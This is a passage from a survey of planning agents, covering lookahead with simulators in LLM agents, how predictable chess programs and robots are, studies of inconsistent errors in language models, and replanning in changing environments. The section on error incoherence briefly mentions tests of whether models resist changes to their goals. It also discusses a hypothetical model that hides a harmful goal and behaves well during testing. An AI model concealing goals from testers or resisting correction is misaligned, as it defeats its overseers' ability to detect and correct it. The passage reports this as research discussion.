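| Agent | No lookahead | Standard simulator | Improved simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the gain came from adding lookahead, and only a little from improving the simulator. With lookahead, GPT-4o solved 31 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 16 that it had solved without it. The test had no version in which the model listed five actions and chose among them without seeing predictions, so part of the improvement may come from just considering alternatives. Using a better model can also help more than adding lookahead. GPT-5 solved 39% of the tasks without lookahead, and Huang and colleagues do not report testing it with lookahead.

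The improved simulator addresses a problem with how researchers usually train simulators. A predicted page that omits only the product the agent needs scores 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of shared words, yet the agent can't take the right action from it. A page that omits only irrelevant products scores 0.80, although it would lead to the same action as the real page. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded the simulator for predictions that made a recorded next action as likely as the real page did.

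Even this simulator was useful only over short sequences of steps. When weaker agents carried out whole shopping tasks inside it, between 82% and 97% of attempts reached the 50-step limit, whereas none did in the real store. The simulator often failed to reproduce the signal that a purchase was complete. Looking one step ahead from a real page avoids most of this problem, because the agent returns to a real observation before it predicts again.

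Simulators can also make tasks too easy. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the smallest agent failed all 200 tasks in the real game, but it succeeded on 85 of them in the standard simulator and 19 in the improved one. A planner that relied on such forecasts would greatly overestimate its chance of success, even if the forecasts sometimes helped it choose between actions.

### When the agent decides whether to look ahead

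In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues found little benefit from a far more accurate simulator. They tested nine models that process images and text on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. At each step, the agent could try an action in the copy or carry it out for real.

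Average success fell for six of the nine models when the simulator was available, with the largest drop for Llama-4-Maverick, from 35% to 27%. It stayed the same for one model and rose for GPT-5-mini (41% to 43%) and GPT-5 (47% to 48%), though increases this small could be due to chance.

The agents differed greatly in how often they used the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of tasks, GPT-5 in 21%, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Access to it barely changed their accuracy.

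When the researchers required agents to simulate each action first, performance fell further, so reluctance to use the simulator does not explain the poor results on its own. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, though this may be partly because they called it more on difficult tasks. The records showed agents getting stuck in loops, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading predictions. Agents often simulated a single guess to confirm it, when they would have learned more by comparing several possibilities.

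This last habit explains much of the conflict with the WebShop result. In WebShop, a fixed program made the agent generate five options, predict the result of each and compare them, and then carried out the choice. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to decide when to simulate, what to try and how to interpret the result. A goal-based agent needs both a simulator and a procedure for comparing predicted results with its goal. An imperfect simulator used with such a procedure helped more than an exact simulator used without one.

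The tasks also differed in what a one-step prediction could add. A WebShop agent cannot see the page behind a link, so a reasonable guess at its contents gives the agent new information. On the frozen lake, the agent can usually see where a move will take it. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation starts from the real current state, so an agent cannot chain predictions into a longer plan. Each simulation also uses up one of the agent's limited steps. Agents that simulated often may therefore have had fewer real moves left, which would lower their success even if they read every prediction correctly.

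Running the WebShop procedure on the tasks of Qian and colleagues, with a separate allowance for simulated steps, would help to distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the experiments with newer models would also help, since the older models' low rates of simulator use may not describe current agents. The most recent model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and it was among the few whose success did not fall when it had a simulator. On the frozen lake, it used the simulator in only a fifth of tasks, and its success rose from 77% to 89%. This hints that stronger models might choose better when to look ahead, but GPT-5 did slightly worse with the simulator at finding places in a building.

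## Measurements of how predictable planning agents are

Researchers have measured how well people can predict both an agent's next action and the result. In board games, they count how often a program chooses the same move as a person. In robotics, they ask people to guess which object a robot is reaching for. With language models, they repeat the same task many times and measure how much the results vary.

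### How often chess programs play the human move

A person guessing a chess program's next move will probably start with what a person would play. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often programs and people choose the same move. They took games from Lichess, where the average rating was about 1525, and grouped them by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900. In each band, they compared the programs' moves with the human moves in about 500,000 positions. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with little time left.

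Stockfish, which then combined alpha–beta search with a hand-written evaluation formula, chose the human move 33–41% of the time. Leela Chess Zero reached 46% at best. Chess websites often weaken a program by limiting its search depth, but this did not make Stockfish play more like weak players. The deepest version tested, which looked 15 moves ahead, matched the moves of players at almost every level most often, although it played far better than they did.

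The programs also disagreed with each other. The 15-move version of Stockfish and a strong version of Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions, although both use the exact rules of chess and have the same goal of winning. Even two versions of Stockfish, with depths of 11 and 15, agreed only 69% of the time. Knowing a planner's goal is therefore not enough to predict many of its moves, as the argument for Vingean uncertainty implies. This is partly because many positions have several good moves. When one move was much better than the next best, the programs chose the same move as people more often.

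McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, a network based on Leela's design that learns to predict human moves. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Maia plays the move with the highest predicted probability, without any search, which makes it a reflex agent. Each version's match rate peaked on players rated close to those in its training data, at between 50.8% and 52.9%. Adding Monte Carlo tree search with 10 simulations per move lowered the rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference.

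These figures measure how closely a program resembles people. Such resemblance is only one way to predict a program, and running a copy of it is another. People disagree, so no program that gives one answer per position could match all of them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses the same measure for Allie, a later program that also models how long people think and when they resign.

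### Search that stays close to human play

Search does not have to make a program less human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, penalized a search for departing from human play. The planner chooses the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the expected reward, and τ is the anchor policy, a network trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(*a*) · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over all actions *a*. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two policies are identical. λ sets how heavily departures from the anchor are penalized.

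For a single decision in which each action has a known value Q(*a*), the best policy makes π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ). Suppose people play a familiar move 80% of the time and an odd one 20% of the time, and their search values are 0.5 and 0.6. The planner plays the odd move 22% of the time with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. If the odd move were better by only 0.01, a planner with λ = 0.1 would play it 22% of the time. The planner therefore departs far from human habits only when the expected gain is large relative to λ.

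For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an existing algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. When it starts from a policy, it already makes approximately this trade-off, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The exploration constant in its selection rule, which was 1.25 in the MuZero example, sets the strength of the penalty. The larger the constant, the closer the search stays to the anchor instead of following its own value estimates. The researchers varied the constant while running 50 simulations per move, using Maia's networks for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted.

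| Players predicted | No search | Constant 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved the predictions for every group when the constant was suitable, but made them worse with the smallest constant. This explains the conflict with the Maia study, which, according to Jacob and colleagues, used the search settings of a standard chess engine. The gain was largest for the strongest chess players, who were also best predicted with a smaller constant. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model that includes planning describes them better.

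Search also made the programs much stronger. At each setting, the searching program played 1,000 games against the same network without search. At some settings, it won more than 90% of the games and still predicted human moves better than the network alone.

They found a similar pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, played without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves. A planner that stays close to human conventions can also score more, possibly because a player's best move in Diplomacy depends on what the other six do.

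Prediction improved only slightly, by at most 1.1 percentage points in chess, and the best setting still failed to predict nearly half of the moves of players rated 1900. The method also depends on a good anchor policy, which requires many records of people doing the same task. Within those limits, the experiments show that a designer can make a planner considerably stronger without making its moves less like a person's.

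### Robots that people watch

A chess opponent knows that the program's goal is to win, but someone working beside a robot often has to work out from its movement which object it is about to pick up. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

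Their mathematical model assumes that observers expect a robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. To infer the goal, the observer compares how well the movement so far fits each possibility. If the robot started at S, has reached Q and has spent a cost of C on the way, the probability of goal G is proportional to

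P(G) · exp(D_G(S) − C − D_G(Q)),

where P(G) is the probability that the observer gave the goal beforehand and D_G is the lowest cost of reaching it from a given point. The exponent is zero if the robot is still on a cheapest route to G. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the extra cost of going to G by way of Q.

For example, suppose a robot is heading for the right-hand of two shelves. Both are four metres ahead, one a metre to the left of its starting line and the other a metre to the right. The path cost is 1 per metre, and the observer initially considers both shelves equally likely. If the robot drives straight to its shelf, then after moving two metres forward it is 2.06 metres from the right shelf and 2.50 from the left, and the observer gives the right shelf a probability of 61%. If the robot instead passes one metre to the right of that point, the distances are 2.06 and 3.20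 metres, and the probability rises to 76%. This detour makes the whole path about 11% longer. The longer path is more legible but less predictable, because an observer who already knew the goal would have expected a straight line.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) studied whether people see the same conflict. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The motion was either direct or curved in an exaggerated way away from the other object. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it from 1 to 7. Others did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

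On average, participants rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the curved one for matching their expectations. Those who had to infer the goal did better with the curved path, scoring 6.75 compared with 5.73 for the direct path on a scale that combined speed and accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation between answers.

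The expected difference in predictability appeared for the dot and the person but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it reached directly, another thought its joints were too stiff for a direct reach, and a third thought it would grasp the object from above. They all knew the goal but had different ideas of what the robot could do and what would be efficient for it. Dennett's warning that an observer may not know what a machine would consider the best move applies to this simple reach.

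Too much exaggeration can make a robot's goal harder to recognise. In a second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven versions of the dot's path, from direct to extremely curved. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 other people only the first half of a path. These viewers were more confident and more often correct when the exaggeration was moderate than when the path was direct or extremely curved. With the most extreme curve, they were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers therefore recommend limiting how far a legible path may depart from the most efficient one.

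Later studies have confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intention better, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), and some have found that it improves people's trust and comfort. A planner that pursues only its task does not produce such motion, so designers have to account for the observer in its objective, which requires a reasonable model of what the observer expects.

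### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Chess programs and robot arms usually pursue a goal that somebody wrote down. With language models, it is less clear what goal, if any, an error serves. A model's mistakes can be predicted from its record only if it keeps making the same ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is the same every time and how much varies.

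They ask a model the same question many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means the model always gives the same wrong answer, and a value near 1 means its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

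Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others. If error is the squared distance from the correct answer's list, every wrong answer has an error of 2.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
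| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| A 60%, the rest spread evenly over B, C and D | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The two models that are right 60% of the time have the same total error, but the one whose wrong answers are spread over three options has the higher error-incoherence. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they found similar patterns with other versions.

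In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would resist changes to its goals. On the software tasks, they compared which automated tests each attempt passed.

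Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held both between questions that needed little reasoning and those that needed a lot, and within individual questions. For each GPQA question, the researchers split a model's answers at their median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same pattern.

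The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent.

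Larger reasoning budgets had a different effect from spontaneous long reasoning. With a higher budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that models with more room to reason may notice and correct mistakes better. The budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's longer and shorter answers to the same question.

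Averaging several answers (ensembling) was more effective. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the example where the model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, averaging four answers reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Ensembling is easy with exam questions but often impossible for an agent acting in the world, because it cannot undo an action to try it several times.

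### The dispute over what the ratio shows

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, does not support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would score close to 1 even though it almost never made mistakes, while a broken program that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.

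The problem with this version of error-incoherence is that it equals the probability of answering correctly when there is only one tempting wrong answer, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.99 as the model improves (last row of the table). This arithmetic cannot explain the result for reasoning length, because questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy. In the example, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence, but the measured value rose.

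Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the ratio is meant to describe what failures look like, not how often they occur. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but they do not deliberately change how it divides into bias and variance. He also thought the critics' example would be a relatively good situation, because if such a model did pursue a goal it had not been trained for, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every run.

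Variance is more useful than the ratio for predicting an agent. An observer who expects the model in the last row to answer A will be right 99% of the time. The model that always answers B is always wrong, but an observer who has seen its record can predict it even better. Both are easier to predict than the models in the middle rows, whose ratios are lower than 0.99.

Other critics argued that reasoning length mainly reflects difficulty. Models reason for longer and make more mistakes on harder questions, and there is no reason for a consistent wrong goal to become more common at the same rate. The comparison within individual questions partly answers this objection because it holds the question fixed. But a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for more. Longer answers would then vary more because of how the question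 is built, even if length itself does not make the model erratic. Sohl-Dickstein considers the link between task length and inconsistent errors extremely robust, but the experiments do not establish its cause.

Variation can also be a good strategy. Choosing at random is the best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, but a measure that compared each choice with a single target would count that randomness as variance. The study avoids the problem by using tasks with defined correct results, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals.

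The two sides disagree most about extrapolation. Critics point out that if a model hid a harmful goal and behaved well during testing, testers could measure only its ordinary mistakes, which could be highly inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would count as having high bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. This follows from the definition of bias, but a test can detect the bias only if it includes a situation in which the model acts on its goal. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of much more capable systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in small models have often continued in large ones.

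After the criticism, one author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Hägele and colleagues revised their public summary to refer to incoherence in errors and to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also warn in the summary that models may still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that their training rewarded, which would add to bias.

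### Does long reasoning count as lookahead?

The study is relevant to planning only to the extent that long reasoning involves predicting the results of actions. A model fixing a program might look ahead by writing that changing one function would break another, then choosing a different change. On a multiple-choice chemistry question, the same model might recall facts, do arithmetic and check its work, while the only action it considers is which answer to choose. Readers cannot tell these activities apart by the number of words the model writes.

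On SWE-bench, the researchers counted actions that the agent had carried out. An agent can take 100 actions while considering only the next one each time, so a long record of actions is not evidence that the agent planned far ahead. The small networks in the optimization experiment, for example, mapped the current position directly to the next step, which makes them reflex agents trained to copy a simple optimizer.

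The results are therefore better evidence about long chains of steps than about search. If a model chooses each step partly at random, an early difference can change every later step unless something corrects it. A search that averages many simulated continuations has some of the stabilizing effect of ensembling, and a program that searches a fixed model without randomness returns the same plan every time. A more direct test of search would be to run one language model on the same tasks with and without a fixed lookahead procedure, like the one in the WebShop experiments, and repeat each task 30 times.

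### How much results vary between runs of a long task

Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, has an agent run a vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models at the time made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. Because results varied this much on the same task, an observer who knew the goal and the average profit could still have been badly wrong about a particular run.

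In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how performance changes with task length. They gave 10 openly available models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes, and the longest at least two hours. Each model tried each task three times with each of two agent programs, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

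Longer tasks reduced performance more in some fields than in others. In software engineering, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A task that takes a person hours may require few difficult decisions from an agent, so its length alone is a poor guide to how reliably the agent will finish it.

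Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making orderly progress and begins to repeat itself or contradict what it has already seen. They detected these by a sudden rise in disorder in the agent's choice of tools. The most capable models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to these models attempting more ambitious strategies with many steps. More elaborate planning may therefore make meltdowns more likely, but a deliberate change of approach could also be counted as a meltdown under this measure. On long tasks, giving agents an additional memory lowered the scores of some models and left the others about the same.

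A simple calculation shows why the outcome of a long task can be hard to predict. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the task. It succeeds 90% of the time on a task of 10 steps, 50% of the time on one of 69 steps, and less than 1% of the time on one of 500. The outcome is hardest to predict at around 69 steps, where success and failure are about equally likely. On longer tasks, failure becomes more likely and therefore easier to predict. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than this model implies. But Khanal and colleagues note that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

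Their paper also cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of customer-service tasks when it had one attempt at each. When it had eight attempts at each, it succeeded every time on only 25% of them. If every task had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The much higher actual figure suggests that the agent was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. An operator who has seen it succeed several times on one task therefore has good reason to expect more than a 61% chance of success the next time, provided that the task stays the same.

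## Experiments in environments that change

A planner works from a model of the world as it was when planning began, so a change during planning or execution can make a good plan bad. In most of the experiments described so far, the environment did not change while the agent planned, and its rules stayed the same. Other researchers have let the environment change and measured how often an agent should replan and how quickly it can correct its model.

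### The dispute over reactive control

In the early 1980s, a typical research robot built a map, computed a complete plan and then carried it out. This was slow, and the plan failed if somebody moved a chair. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that linked sensors almost directly to motors. He argued that a robot should keep looking at the world instead of consulting a stored model of it. In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played a fast video game by reacting to what was on the screen, without making plans. In the same year, Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which a computer works out in advance to give the robot a reaction for every situation it could meet. A robot with a universal plan is a reflex agent whose rules come from earlier planning, like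 the parcel robot that stores its directions overnight.

Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that stored reactions cannot cover every situation, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of facts that matter. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million situations, and 100 give about 10³⁰. A short rule can cover many situations, but Ginsberg argued that most possible sets of reactions have no short description. Chapman answered that real tasks have far more structure than an arbitrary set of reactions. He wrote a small reactive program for a block-stacking problem that Ginsberg had presented as too hard for such a system.

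These arguments did not settle how fast the world has to change before planning stops being worth the time it takes.

### Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in which the agent scored by reaching holes before they vanished. They varied the rate of change, the time the agent needed to make a plan, and its commitment (how long it followed a plan before reconsidering). A "bold" agent finished every plan it started, and a "cautious" one replanned at every step.

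The bold agent did better when planning was slow, because the cautious one spent most of its time planning. But when planning was quick and the world changed fast, the cautious agent did better, because the bold one kept walking toward holes that no longer existed. A third strategy is to keep a plan but replan when the target vanishes.

An invented example compares the three strategies. Suppose there is always a hole 10 steps away, each step takes one time unit, and holes vanish at random after lasting L units on average. If making a plan takes one unit, the bold agent needs T = 11 units to reach a hole, and the cautious agent needs T = 20. The hole is still there on arrival with probability e^(−T/L). The bold agent always takes the full T units, so it fills e^(−T/L)/T holes per unit of time. An agent that notices at once when its hole has vanished, and turns to another, takes L(1 − e^(−T/L))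 units per attempt on average. The table gives the number of holes filled in 100 time units.

| Average life of a hole | Time to make a plan | Bold | Cautious | Replans when target vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Replanning at every step beats the bold strategy only in the last row, where change is fast and planning takes little time. The agent that watches its target plans only once per hole, but still gets the main benefit of frequent replanning, which is giving up early on a target it can no longer reach. The example leaves out another benefit: an agent that replans often may notice a new hole closer than its target.

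In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to its hole. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. More committed agents generally scored higher, but beyond some point extra commitment did not raise scores further.

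As the rate of change increased, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one rose to a peak and then fell, but it never became negative. It was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world the agents usually had time to consider everything, and in the fastest both failed at nearly every task. Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating hurts performance more, which favours commitment. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts performance more too.

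The committed agent in this study would still reconsider if a new option looked important enough, so it was not completely bold. This may be why it never fell behind, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent, which did when planning took little time and the environment changed quickly.

### Language models that plan while the world moves

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a modern version of this experiment with language models. The models played three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake toward food, and cooking with a partner. The game advanced after the model had produced a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), even if it was still reasoning. If the model had not chosen an action by then, the game applied a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

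The planning agent, based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, thought for as long as it needed and then carried out a sequence of moves. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. In one snake game, the snake kept moving while the agent analysed an old position, and the finished plan steered the snake into a wall.

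A second agent, based on the faster model DeepSeek-V3, had to answer within each step. Time pressure hardly affected it, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones because it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. Wen and colleagues call this agent reactive, although a language model that writes some reasoning before it moves is not necessarily a reflex agent. The slow model scored 0.01 when forced to stop early, compared with 0.39 for the fast model, because it had usually not reached a usable action by then.

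The best design ran both models at once. The slow model kept planning, while the fast model chose each move using the latest game state and whatever the slow model had written so far. The design's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder. The agent had a plan available but never had to wait for it, which is close to what Brooks's critics and supporters each wanted.

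Frequent replanning can also hurt performance when the environment doesn't change while the agent plans. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had the language model Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. They tested it on exploring an unfamiliar network of locations and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, the agent did best at an intermediate frequency. Planning took up no time in the environment, so the researchers attribute the worse results from more frequent planning to instability. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most.

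On an unchanged map, replanning gives an A* agent no reason to turn back, because after the first step of a shortest route, the rest is still a shortest route. But a language model can write a different plan each time it replans, and switching between two reasonable plans may be worse than finishing either. Paglieri and colleagues found that telling a model to plan "only when necessary" did not work reliably. A much smaller Llama model, trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning, learned to choose when to plan. It slightly outscored the larger model in Crafter (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens.

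### FF-Replan and problems that punish mistakes

Replanning can sometimes take the place of reasoning about uncertainty. In 2004, the International Planning Competition added a track for problems in which actions have random results. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities. It converted each problem into one without chance, for instance by assuming that a robot hand that sometimes drops blocks never does. It passed the result to FF, a fast conventional planner, and followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from the new state. FF-Replan also performed best on the 2006 competition's problems, although it was not an official entry.

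Its success surprised researchers, and some suggested that replanning might be enough for probabilistic problems in general. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) responded by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, where ignoring the probabilities can lead to poor decisions. In one, a car has to cross a road network, and each stretch of road may give it a flat tyre. The shortest route has few spare tyres, while a longer one has a spare at every stop.

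FF-Replan assumes there will be no flats, so it takes the short route. Suppose the chance of a flat is one half per stretch and five stretches end at places without a spare. The car then gets through only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), although the long route would always succeed. Once the car is stranded, replanning is useless because no plan exists. The parcel robot could recover from the locked door because it could walk back, but replanning would have failed if a door had locked behind it. Later competitions shifted toward such problems, and FF-Replan no longer dominated.

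A language-model agent faces a similar choice when it cannot see everything it needs. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal with agents that plan only as far as they have seen. One task was to reach a coin in a building with nine rooms whose connections were hidden. Both kinds of agent solved similar numbers of problems, but the guessing agents attempted more impossible moves. When the researchers gave the guessing agents accurate statistics, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of the buildings, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the other agents. Without such statistics, their guesses were usually wrong and the saving was small.

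A wrong guess in this task led to one rejected move, but in a world with dead ends it could make the whole task fail. Huang and colleagues also found that models treated the statistics almost as facts, which would be dangerous if the building had since changed. They did not test outdated statistics.

### A test from animal learning

The agents so far could see the change or learn of it from a failed action. An agent that learns its model must also work out how one new observation affects its decisions elsewhere. If the parcel robot learns that the office at the end of the corridor has closed, it should leave the mail room in another direction the next morning, without walking down the corridor again.

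Psychologists have tested for this ability in animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate the same food with no lever present. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered food, so they could not learn by pressing it that it led to the food that had made them ill. A rat that predicts the result of pressing should immediately press less, while one that acts from habit should press as much as before. The rats pressed less. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, as though the action had become a habit.

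van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted tests of this kind for artificial agents, citing a related experiment on people by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two places, T1 and T2, that end an attempt and give a reward. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts near it can never see the rest of the environment. The experiment has three phases:

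1. The agent trains everywhere until it has stopped improving. T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2, so from most places it should go to T1.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now trains only inside the passage around T1, where it can discover the change but cannot practise going to T2.
3. The agent trains everywhere again with the new rewards, and researchers regularly test whether it goes to T2 from the middle.

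An agent with a correct model and a thorough planning method should head for T2 from the beginning of phase 3. It knows from phase 1 how to get there and what it is worth, and from phase 2 that T1 is now worth less. An agent without a model has to relearn its route by trial and error. The LoCA regret measures how much relearning it needs:

regret = Σ (1 − *f_i*) · Δ,

where *f_i* is the fraction of attempts in the *i*-th test that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from then on, its regret is 1,500 steps. An ideal planner has a regret of zero.

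In a small maze, an agent that learned a model and fully replanned with it had zero regret on the test, even when the researchers made it learn slowly. Two standard methods without a model, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, had regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps.

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a cart up a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). It had therefore carried over useful knowledge, but it still needed retraining on a simple task, although it searches a learned model before every move and had set records on video games. Doubling its search budget to 100 simulations made no substantial difference.

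### Why learned models failed to adapt

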